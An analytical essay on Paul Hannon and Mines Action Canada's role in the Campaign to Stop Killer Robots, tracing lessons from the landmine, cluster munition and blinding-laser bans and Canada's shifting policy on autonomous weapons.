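# Paul Hannon and Mines Action Canada's campaign for a treaty banning autonomous weapons

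## Who is Paul Hannon, and how did a landmine organisation come to campaign against killer robots?

Paul Hannon is a Canadian disarmament campaigner. From July 1998 until 2023 he was executive director of Mines Action Canada, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 1994 to work for a ban on landmines. In 2012 Mines Action Canada and six other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners tend to call them "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", while diplomats tend to say "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

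Hannon worked in international development before he began campaigning against weapons. Mines Action Canada's biography of him lists fifteen years in that field, with Oxfam Canada, the International Development Research Centre, the Mozambique Task Force and others. He had also worked for the federal government and a large Canadian financial institution. At Oxfam he knew how landmines were affecting community programmes in Latin America and Africa, and he writes in *The Legacy of the Fight to Ban Landmines and Cluster Munitions* that a humanitarian mission to Rwanda in February 1995 convinced him to do more about the problem. He began to volunteer at Mines Action Canada. When governments gathered in Ottawa in December 1997 to sign the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, his job was to help visiting campaigners get around the city to speak at schools and churches and meet parliamentarians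 and journalists. Six months later he left Oxfam to become Mines Action Canada's first executive director.

Hannon therefore mostly inherited the landmine victory. While the treaty was taking shape, Celina Tuttle coordinated Mines Action Canada and Valerie Warmington chaired it. When Hannon later cited the lessons of the landmine ban, he spoke for an organisation that had helped bring it about, and as someone who had watched from close by.

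Hannon stayed at the organisation for 25 years. In January 2023 the board of Mines Action Canada (2023) announced that Erin Hunt, who had started there as a youth volunteer in 2003, would share the directorship with him until he retired that July. He has since signed as the organisation's former executive director.

### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near. Armies laid mines in great numbers through the twentieth century and seldom recorded where, so the mines kept killing farmers and children after the soldiers had left. In October 1992, six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Mines Action Canada became its Canadian member.

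The coalition was small at first. Science for Peace's *The Mines Action Coalition* (1996) describes a steering committee, a part-time coordinator and a 200-dollar contribution from any group that wanted a vote. The coalition sent an information package to every member of parliament and got the public to write so many letters that the foreign ministry ranked landmines among the three subjects Canadians wrote to it about most.

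The foreign affairs minister, André Ouellet, was receptive to the letters. He thought it futile to pay for clearing mines while armies were laying new ones, but the defence ministry resisted him. Collins (1998) writes in *The Ottawa Process* that Ouellet said his "personal view" was that mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, a desk officer in his ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, which then flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy, though it was hardly a policy yet. In January 1996, Ouellet and the defence minister jointly declared a moratorium on the production, export and operational use of anti-personnel mines.

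Internationally, efforts to ban landmines were stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty framework under which states add separate protocols restricting or banning particular weapons. By custom its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one state can block a proposal. States discussed landmines there in Vienna in September 1995 but could not agree. In Geneva in the spring of 1996, they agreed to tighter rules on the use of mines but not to a ban. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* reports that about 40 countries at Geneva wanted a ban and 57 wanted only limits.

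At the close of the Geneva meeting, the Canadian delegation announced another conference later that year for countries that favoured a ban. Fifty states took part in the conference, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more observed. Most expected only to sign a declaration of good intentions. In the closing session, Lloyd Axworthy, who had succeeded Ouellet as foreign minister, invited every government to come back to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

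Campaigners gave Axworthy a standing ovation. Many diplomats were appalled, or at least doubtful, including, according to Collins, many whose governments supported a ban. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council had publicly opposed pursuing a ban this way. But Axworthy's invitation meant that governments that disliked the idea could stay away and the others would sign without them.

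The negotiation that followed, which came to be known as the Ottawa Process, took fourteen months:

- In February 1997 representatives of 111 countries met in Vienna to discuss a first draft, which the Austrian government had written.
- In June, at Brussels, 97 countries signed a declaration setting out what the treaty must contain: a comprehensive ban on use, stockpiling, production and transfer, the destruction of existing stocks, and help with clearance.
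- In September a three-week conference in Oslo adopted the final text.
- On 3 and 4 December 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

The treaty, usually called the Ottawa Treaty or the Mine Ban Treaty, came into force on 1 March 1999. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty went ahead without the consent of the United States, Russia and China, and the drawback was that they had still not joined two decades later.

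The campaigners had more access than such groups normally get. Warmington sat on Canada's official delegation at Oslo, and campaigners commented on the draft line by line, though governments shut them out of some expert sessions. They also challenged the Canadian government when they needed to. In the summer of 1997 a Canadian official told Mines Action Canada that he could perhaps understand an exception for the mines on the Korean border, which Washington wanted to keep. Tuttle replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" When Canada backed extra time for the Americans in the last hours at Oslo, Mines Action Canada issued a press release accusing its own government of selling out.

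The political scientist Max Cameron, whom Collins quotes, judged that the treaty met the campaigners' original aims point by point. Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver were more critical and asked who had elected the NGOs. Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby argued that the ban had been achievable because it served established state and military interests. Collins partly concedes this, writing that armies had to change their arsenals but not necessarily their doctrine. That concession matters for anyone who wants to get another weapon banned in the same way.

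### From mines to other weapons

The landmine campaign produced an approach to weapons that its veterans call humanitarian disarmament. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, defines it as an effort to reduce the human suffering and environmental harm that arms cause, by establishing norms and putting them into practice. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at the clinic and at Human Rights Watch, says traditional disarmament aims first to protect the security of states, while humanitarian disarmament aims to end human suffering. A treaty limiting missiles so that neither side gains an edge is an example of the traditional kind, while the Ottawa Treaty is humanitarian because it includes duties to clear land and help survivors.

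If a weapon is wrong because of what it does to people, the same objection can apply to other weapons. Under Hannon, Mines Action Canada went from helping to ban landmines to campaigning against cluster munitions, canisters that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many of the bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Hannon says he was persuaded by Rae McGrath, a founder of the Mines Advisory Group, who gave a talk in Ottawa, and by Titus Peachey, whose work he kept coming across in his reading. "We adjusted our mandate a little," he writes. Mines Action Canada became a founding member of the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, and in December 2008 94 states signed a treaty in Oslo banning cluster munitions.

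By then two international coalitions were doing similar work with many of the same members. Mines Action Canada credits Hannon with leading the process that merged them in 2011. Much of the merging must have happened earlier, since ICBL-CMC's *Annual Report 2011* shows the two campaigns working under one structure, with a board of 17 organisations, from 1 January 2011. Hannon went on to serve as vice-chair of the board. He also involved Mines Action Canada in founding a network against the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, and set up training programmes for young campaigners. His successor, Hunt, came from those programmes.

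By the time autonomous weapons came up, Mines Action Canada had already widened its remit more than once, and Hannon had spent years working on coalition boards, mergers and monitoring reports. A large difference from the landmine and cluster bomb campaigns was that there were no victims who could come to Geneva and speak, because fully autonomous weapons, as the campaigners themselves said, did not yet exist.

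### New York and London

Academics were the first to organise against autonomous weapons. In 2009 four of them, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey later said that most of the time it had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". Jody Williams called for a ban in a journal article in April 2011, and Article 36, a British group that works on the harm weapons do, called for one in March 2012.

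They lacked a coalition. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch, where she works, invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They met in New York on 19 October 2012, and representatives of seven organisations agreed to set up a campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) lists the seven as Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi (now PAX), the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and Mines Action Canada. Two more groups, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and Japan's Association for Aid and Relief, soon joined, making a steering committee of nine.

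Many of these people knew each other from the earlier bans, so Mines Action Canada's involvement was unsurprising. Williams, who chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, had coordinated the landmine campaign. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the merged landmine and cluster munition coalition. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions, and Mary Wareham, the new campaign's first coordinator, had worked on both treaties.

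On 22 April 2013, the day before the public launch, about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London to work out their demands. *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) lists Hannon as the only participant from Mines Action Canada and as co-leader, with Laura Boillot of Article 36, of the workshop on campaigning at the national level. The workshops ran on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to individuals, so the conclusions of Hannon's workshop cannot be attributed to him. Campaigners there planned to press members of parliament to get their governments to state a policy. They also complained that they needed better information about the threat, which was hard to find because the weapons didn't exist.

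The campaign went public the next day. Mines Action Canada's launch statement, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. A pre-emptive ban is one that states agree before anyone has used the weapon. CCW members had set a precedent in 1995, when they agreed a protocol against lasers designed to blind, the same year their talks on landmines failed at Vienna. Hannon contributed two sentences to the statement, drawing the lesson from the landmine ban that governments should not wait for a global crisis before they act.

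In the same statement, Sharkey described the weapons as computer-directed systems that, once launched, would find and attack targets without further human involvement, not the self-willed machines seen in films. The drones that armies flew at the time fell outside this definition because a remote pilot still chose what to hit and when. The campaigners worried about removing the human from that decision. They argued that a machine could not tell soldiers from civilians well enough or judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, and that if it killed the wrong people, it would be unclear who was responsible.

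This led to the standard that the campaign has used ever since, meaningful human control, which means that a person must make the real decision to use force. Someone who presses a button merely because a screen prompts them to would presumably not count, but it is hard to say how much judgement, information or time the person needs. The founders knew they hadn't answered that question, and the London meeting's list of research needs included what "adequate/meaningful human control" is and how to ensure it. Most people grasp the principle at once, but the campaign had yet to define it when it went to governments.

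The two meetings explain why published dates for the founding differ. Mines Action Canada's biography of Hannon gives 2012, the year of the New York meeting, as the year the organisation co-founded the campaign, while its *Biennial Report* for 2023 to 2025 gives 2013, the year of the launch. A May 2014 press release from Mines Action Canada quotes "Paul Hannon, Executive Director at Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the Campaign". "Co-founder" here refers to the organisation, though a quick reader could take it to mean Hannon. The campaign's own accounts of 19 October 2012 name the groups that took part but not the individuals.

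Hannon had standing in the campaign because he headed one of the seven groups. He sat on the steering committee and became its treasurer, but he was not one of the five principal spokespersons the campaign offered to the press at the launch (Williams, Sharkey, Goose, Nash and Wareham). The coalition has since grown to more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries. Now called Stop Killer Robots, it asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, which is broader than the simple ban it sought in 2013. Mines Action Canada still sits on the steering committee.

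## Does the landmine ban show how to stop killer robots?

Hannon worked out the landmine lesson at more length in an essay that Mines Action Canada published on the day of the launch, 23 April 2013. He was writing for the general public and left some of the steps for the reader to fill in. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Landmines were an advanced weapon in their day, and people sometimes called them the "perfect soldier".
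2. Once soldiers had laid a mine, no human being controlled whom it would hit or when. The same was true of cluster bomblets once a plane or gun had released them.
3. That made both weapons indiscriminate by nature. They killed children as readily as soldiers and went on killing after the war was over.
4. Governments banned landmines only after armies had used them widely, so clearing land and caring for victims still goes on under a successful treaty.
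5. Governments banned cluster munitions earlier in their spread and so prevented more harm. Member states have destroyed tens of millions of bomblets that nobody had yet dropped.
6. Fully autonomous weapons would also kill with no human in control, and no army has used them yet.
7. Governments should therefore ban them before anyone does.

Hannon also argues that the technology will fail and that the weapons will spread. Planes crash, computers freeze and satellite navigation sends people to the wrong place, so he expects armed robots with nobody in control to go wrong too. He cites Libya, North Korea and Syria as evidence that "desperate dictators and rogue states" get hold of advanced arms, and says terrorists and criminals can get them as well. Both claims apply to many other weapons, such as guided missiles. But when an autonomous weapon malfunctions, nobody is there to notice and call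 off the attack. The danger of spread supports a ban only if the ban would keep advanced militaries from developing the weapons.

Hannon draws two lessons from landmines. One is that the trouble starts when no person is in control at the moment of harm, and the other is that governments should act before there is a crisis. Accepting one doesn't require accepting the other. Someone can want dangerous weapons banned early even if they think an autonomous drone is nothing like a mine. Others may think the two are very alike but doubt that governments will ever act before people have died.

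### Is an autonomous weapon like a landmine?

A mine cannot distinguish a farmer's foot from a soldier's boot. An autonomous weapon has cameras and software for telling one thing from another, and its defenders expect it to do this better than frightened or exhausted soldiers. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports for The New York Times that some experts even think the law should one day require AI in weapons, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb hits whatever is there.

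This objection is to the inference from "no human in control" to "indiscriminate". The inference holds for mines, because if no person chooses the victim, nothing does. But a machine with sensors could choose its targets, so Hannon also has to argue that it would choose badly.

Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper *Precedent for Preemption*, written for CCW diplomats, gives reasons for the campaigners' opposition to autonomous weapons. It argues that the machines would lack the understanding of human behaviour needed to tell fighters from civilians, and that they might fail to recognise a wounded soldier who is out of the fight. Better software could weaken both points. The worry about excessive harm to civilians seems stronger. Harm is excessive only in relation to the military gain, which depends on what a commander is trying to achieve, and a drone's camera cannot detect that.

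Hannon had another reply that doesn't depend on accuracy. In a May 2014 press release from Mines Action Canada, he said that the weapons would threaten the right to life and the principle of dignity, and that governments should refuse them "for any purpose". On this view, using a machine that never made a mistake would still be wrong. That may be the better argument, but the landmine ban gives it little support. Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality* that the Ottawa Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. States were banning a weapon that maimed people on foot. Nobody chooses the victim of an anti-vehicle mine either, so the absence of a human decision was not enough by itself for states to ban a mine.

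The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, has published on its blog a narrower proposal that fits the precedent better. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, just as the Ottawa Treaty banned only anti-personnel mines.

The comparison with mines is strongest on a point Hannon makes only in passing, that mines kept killing because they could not detect that the war had ended. Nobody could recall them once the reason for laying them had lapsed. An autonomous weapon has the same defect to the extent that it operates for a long time, over a wide area, and out of contact with its operators. A drone that patrols a district for a week, however good its cameras are, is much more like a mine than one that flies for ten minutes toward a known trench.

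### Can governments ban a weapon that has no victims yet?

The lesson about timing rests on a loose comparison of two treaties. Hannon says that cluster munitions were much more expensive and sophisticated than mines, which alone could explain why armies had scattered fewer of them by the time of the ban. We also don't know how many of the destroyed bomblets anyone would have dropped. Still, Hannon is surely right about the modest claim that an earlier ban leaves less to clean up, since destroyed bomblets can't be left in fields.

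The harder question is whether governments will act early. Hannon ended his essay with the hundreds of thousands of people hurt by mines and cluster munitions, then asked governments to ban autonomous weapons, which had hurt nobody. This campaign would therefore have to succeed without victims, who had done the most to bring about the landmine ban.

Mines Action Canada pointed to a different precedent, the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, known as Protocol IV. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) is an unsigned memorandum for the diplomats who met in Geneva that May for the first CCW talks on autonomous weapons. It traces the protocol back to the mid-1970s, when Sweden raised the subject at two expert conferences and got almost no support. Switzerland joined Sweden in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. In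 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW. France wanted the conference to address landmines, but Sweden and the ICRC used the opportunity to press for a ban on blinding lasers.

Several military powers were reluctant. The United States worried about losing the lasers it used to guide weapons, so Sweden and others agreed to limit the ban to lasers used against people. At the review conference in the autumn of 1995, the working group on lasers met officially only four times, and the states expected to object kept quiet. The group sent the conference a nearly complete text on 12 October, and the conference agreed to it the next day.

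The ICRC had no soldiers blinded by lasers to show the delegates, so its publicity campaign used photographs of men blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch describes the campaign as particularly effective. Campaigners can therefore make up for a lack of victims if an older weapon has caused the same injury. Hannon's essay uses people hurt by mines in a similar way, although a mine injury shows what an explosion does to a body and reveals little about who or what made the decision to attack.

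Mines Action Canada drew five lessons from the protocol, among them that public revulsion can be enough to ban a weapon and that "pre-emptive bans can work". To support the second, it says that the protocol halted American and Chinese work on blinding lasers and that no one has used them in any conflict. The record of non-use is impressive, but the claim about its cause is shakier. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon announced its own directive against such weapons shortly before the American delegation spoke at the conference, so Washington had already changed its position by the time states adopted the text. Human Rights Watch is more cautious about the ban's effect, saying that its stigma "may have contributed" to the weapons' absence.

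The protocol is also narrower than what the campaign asked for. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using or transferring the lasers, but its first article does not prohibit developing or producing them.

Hannon cited the protocol again some years later, after diplomats in Geneva had spent much of their time on how to define an autonomous weapon. Speaking by video link from Ottawa, he told the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has held the formal talks since 2017, that Protocol IV defines "permanent blindness" but not a laser weapon. In the statement, which Mines Action Canada published, he said the missing definition "did not prevent negotiations nor stop it from being an effective Protocol".

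He is right about the text, and right that diplomats can use definitions to delay a decision. But the text does describe what it bans: laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. Everyone in 1995 knew what a laser was, and the purpose of the design was enough to identify which lasers were banned. Autonomy is harder to pin down because it comes in degrees, and a change of software can let a piloted drone fly without a pilot. Hannon proposed that a treaty include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This avoids having to define the weapon, but it requires deciding what counts as "meaningful".

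Critics of the precedent have a simpler explanation, which is that states gave up blinding lasers because the weapons had little military value. Human Rights Watch partly agrees. It writes that the lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", while autonomous weapons could revolutionise it, and concludes that this makes a ban more pressing. It does make a ban more desirable, but also less likely, because states are most reluctant to give up the weapons that matter most. The campaigners' paper does not really address this problem.

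One argument from the laser talks appeals to a state's self-interest. At the ICRC's 1991 meeting, experts estimated that rich countries would keep their monopoly on the lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, after which everyone would have them. A government that believes this may prefer that nobody has the weapon, however useful it would be in the meantime. Hannon's remark about dictators and terrorists makes a similar point, and it is probably the best argument to use with a general who is unmoved by the others.

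### What the Ottawa Treaty achieved, and who has left it

The mine ban is the campaigners' main example, so its record matters. In 2013 Hannon wrote that "all the trend lines are positive", but that is no longer true. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that landmines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report carried in The New Indian Express, places 1,891 of the casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where refugees are returning to mined land.

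These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect, since they rise and fall with wars and include munitions the treaty doesn't cover. A better measure is who lays the mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) names Russia and Myanmar as extensive users. Neither has joined the treaty, and it has not restrained them.

The landmine ban seems to have restrained the United States, which never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that Washington stopped producing anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. This is the best evidence for the campaigners' claim that the stigma a ban creates also restrains countries that haven't joined. The restraint ended when a government decided it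 wanted the mines. On 2 December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lifts the geographic limits on their use and lets commanders decide where to lay them.

By then members had started to leave. Five European states that border Russia gave notice in the summer of 2025 and left after the six-month wait the treaty requires. Delval and Rogers give most of the dates when the five joined. Abramson and Brussels Signal (2025) give the dates when they left, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five have now gone.

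| State | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2025) attributes the decision to the country's "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment". Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. Ukraine could not withdraw because the treaty does not let a state leave while it is fighting a war, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending its obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and the other members rejected it at their meeting that December.

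The landmine treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, which supports Hannon's point about how long the work goes on when a ban comes late. But the five states that left had joined in quiet years and withdrew when they felt threatened. That fits the critics' argument about lasers, that a ban holds while the weapon seems dispensable. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to hold among states that think they may need the weapons soon.

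A treaty banning autonomous weapons would also lack one of the Ottawa Treaty's practical strengths. Members of the Ottawa Treaty had to destroy their stocks, so a state that changes its mind has to build or buy new mines. An army that gave up autonomous targeting but kept its drones could get the capability back with a software update.

### After the first use

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reported in August that no human pilot had been guiding that drone. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas. Each carried a small Nvidia computer. The one in the attack was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used for steering and the code listing what it had been trained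 to recognise. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where the software would pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. But reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

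The drone barely fits the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the petrol station and left the machine to choose a tank. Defenders of the technology could say that the crime was the person's decision to attack a petrol station. The software was searching for propane tanks, as its makers intended, and better image recognition wouldn't have made the petrol station a lawful target. The deaths look more like the malfunction in Hannon's essay, because the drone seems to have killed the three by missing its target. His warning about spread also holds up. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and although Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, resellers supply enough of them that it keeps turning up in Russian weapons. Parts that cheap and common are also very hard to restrict by treaty, which is a problem for the campaign.

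Zaporizhzhia was probably not the first use. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024 to kill whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* repeats this account, which rests largely on his word. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which has no parts for communicating with an operator and has selected targets independently. Human Rights Watch forecast well in 2015 when it expected such weapons in "years, not decades".

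So a ban before first use is no longer possible. Hannon had written that the time to stop the weapons was not "after their first use", and in his statement from Ottawa he asked whether later diplomats would have to write a treaty for the civilian victims of autonomous weapons because this generation had missed its chance. But his comparison of the landmine and cluster munition treaties supports a ban even after first use. Cluster munitions had also been used before they were banned, and he counted that ban as prevention because they had not yet spread as far as mines. Autonomous drones are at a similar or earlier stage. Meduza reports that armies use machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after a person has picked the target, and that drones that pick their own targets are still experimental. ICRC (2026) now makes a similar argument, praising bans that came before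 weapons were "widely developed and used".

Falling back in this way changes which precedent applies. Protocol IV dealt with a weapon that nobody had used and few armies missed, so it is a less useful guide to one that two armies are testing on each other. The landmine and cluster munition bans are closer precedents, and the campaign now has a named victim, which it lacked in 2013. It may struggle to identify many more, because a mine injury is easy to recognise but a drone strike looks the same from the ground whether or not the drone had a pilot. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators needed the wreckage and an unlocked computer to find out.

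## What did Hannon and Mines Action Canada ask of Canada, and what did they get?

In October 2013, six months after the campaign's launch, Hannon called on the Canadian government to adopt a comprehensive national policy on autonomous weapons. By April 2014, Mines Action Canada was also asking the government to immediately ban developing or deploying them in Canada, and to lead the way to a treaty as it had with landmines.

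Only the treaty would have caused the government much trouble, because leading a campaign for one was likely to mean a quarrel with the United States. A domestic ban would have stopped no known work. In April 2014 the campaigners had no evidence that any Canadian company was developing such weapons, and the defence department had assured them that it had not contracted any research. Hannon told reporters that this proved little, because "there's not a lot of transparency on this".

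### A cool reception in Ottawa

The Canadian government hardly had a position on autonomous weapons at first. Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach in Ottawa, Canada* (2014) records that in November 2013 a Canadian official in Geneva called them "an emerging issue" that needed "further discussion and thought". Canada did support the proposal to start talks.

Mines Action Canada took the subject to Parliament on 28 and 29 April 2014, with a breakfast briefing for parliamentarians, a half-hour press session, a public talk and a meeting of Ottawa organisations. Speakers included Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Hannon made his landmine argument to reporters and added that his group did not object to military robots for non-combat work such as transport.

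Only Liberal and New Democratic (NDP) members came to the breakfast, according to Global News' *Stop killer war machines*, and the Conservative government did not react directly. Mines Action Canada was asking for leadership on a new treaty from a government that had yet to sign the Arms Trade Treaty or ratify the ban on cluster munitions, which was more than five years old.

The organisation also started a petition, "Keep Killer Robots Fiction", to ask the government for the domestic ban and for support for a global one. The first notable response that year came from Clearpath Robotics, a company in Kitchener, Ontario, which promised on 13 August 2014 not to "manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy called in an open letter for an international ban on the development of killer robots. Mines Action Canada called Clearpath the first robotics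 company to make such a pledge, and Hannon said he was proud that it was Canadian.

Clearpath did research and development work for militaries, so its pledge meant giving up possible business. The pledge bound only Clearpath, and only for as long as the firm chose to keep it. But Clearpath endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by name, which is clearer evidence of influence than anything the government did in those years.

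### A promise and an unanswered letter

Before the federal election of October 2015, the Liberal Party made a written commitment on autonomous weapons, which Mines Action Canada's *2016* (2016) quotes in full. The party said the weapons raised serious ethical questions "that must be studied and understood". It promised to work with experts and civil society on "appropriate policies to address the use and proliferation of autonomous weapon systems", but did not mention a ban. The Liberals won, and in January 2016 Mines Action Canada complained that the new government had yet to share a national policy.

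The Canadian government reviewed its defence policy in 2016 and published a new one the next year. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, found only one sentence in it relevant to autonomous weapons, a commitment to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. In *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed*, Project Ploughshares objects that the policy does not define "appropriate" or rule out cases where no human involvement is necessary. The institute also quotes Rear Admiral Casper Donovan, who said that the navy had not explicitly told itself it had a red line, "but there is clearly a red line", and that it was not connecting AI to weapons. Donovan may well have described the navy's practice accurately, but his statement was not the policy Hannon had asked for.

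In November 2017 more than 200 Canadian AI experts wrote to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, asking Canada to lead on autonomous weapons. Support among researchers had grown since 2013, when 14 of the 272 signatories to a similar call published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control were based in Canada. Hannon told diplomats in Geneva in April 2018 that the Canadian experts were "still waiting for a response" (Mines Action Canada, 2018).

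Hannon had made his own appeal a few weeks earlier, in a talk to the Halifax branch of the Canadian International Council, a foreign policy society. In the accompanying essay, he wrote that it was decision time for Canada. He argued that a third revolution in warfare was coming and that, unusually, "we can stop this revolution before it starts", before anyone was hurt. Mines Action Canada quotes him asking whether Canada had the will to do so, "and more importantly the courage to use it".

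In May 2018 the government in effect replied that a ban would be "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist", as quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for members of parliament (Shapiro, 2019). Hannon thought a ban was timely for the same reason.

### The mandate letter of December 2019

A Canadian prime minister gives each minister a public letter of instructions, called a mandate letter. On 13 December 2019 Trudeau released his letter to the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne. Shapiro reports that in it Trudeau told Champagne to work internationally towards a ban on "the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems".

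This was the campaign's high point in Canada, and it reversed the position of Canadian diplomats. They had argued that a weapon making its own decisions would already break international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, so a ban would add nothing. Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020) suggests that governments holding this view had begun to doubt it as AI advanced and removed people further from what a weapon did.

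A week after the letter came out, Shapiro wrote that Canada had not yet issued a formal statement in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons and was not among the 29 governments the campaign listed as supporters. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States opposed a ban.

The wording also let a minister sincerely support a ban on fully autonomous weapons and still hold the old view that no new treaty was needed. Canada later explained that by "fully autonomous" it means a weapon without appropriate human involvement, which it considers already illegal. The instruction would have committed Canada to something definite only if the government had also said how much human involvement is enough.

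### What became of the instruction

Champagne set out Canada's foreign policy priorities in Montreal on 21 February 2020 and did not mention autonomous weapons. The instruction passed to his successor, Marc Garneau, but seems to have disappeared when Mélanie Joly took over. In *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022), Project Ploughshares concludes that the instruction "was never implemented".

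Canada had already joined a different effort in March 2022, when it sponsored a set of principles and good practices with the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The principles appeared to be voluntary. Canada did not sign a proposal by another group of 23 countries, including Austria and Ireland, for limits on certain kinds of weapon. Project Ploughshares attributes this partly to the wishes of allies and partly to a difference within the government, with the defence department keener than the foreign ministry to keep its options open.

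In December 2023, Canada voted for UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, which asked states for their views on autonomous weapons. Its 2024 reply, *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is the fullest account of its policy. Canada opposes fully autonomous weapons because removing people would make it hard to trace who was responsible. It accepts that a binding treaty is one option, but finds it "unclear at this stage" what gaps in the law a treaty would fill.

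That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Canada proposes that states next agree on what human involvement the law requires, because they currently don't. A rule whose content is unsettled looks a lot like a gap. Canada could reply that states can agree on an interpretation without a treaty, and its own suggestions don't involve one. They are broad principles, updated national procedures and voluntary exchanges about how states review new weapons.

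Canada's later statements were no bolder. The Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025), delivered in New York that October, said that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law and did not mention a ban. A month later, the Government of Canada's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW praised "incremental progress" and called for "meaningful human control where it is required". Meaningful human control is the campaign's own standard, but "where it is required" leaves open when it applies.

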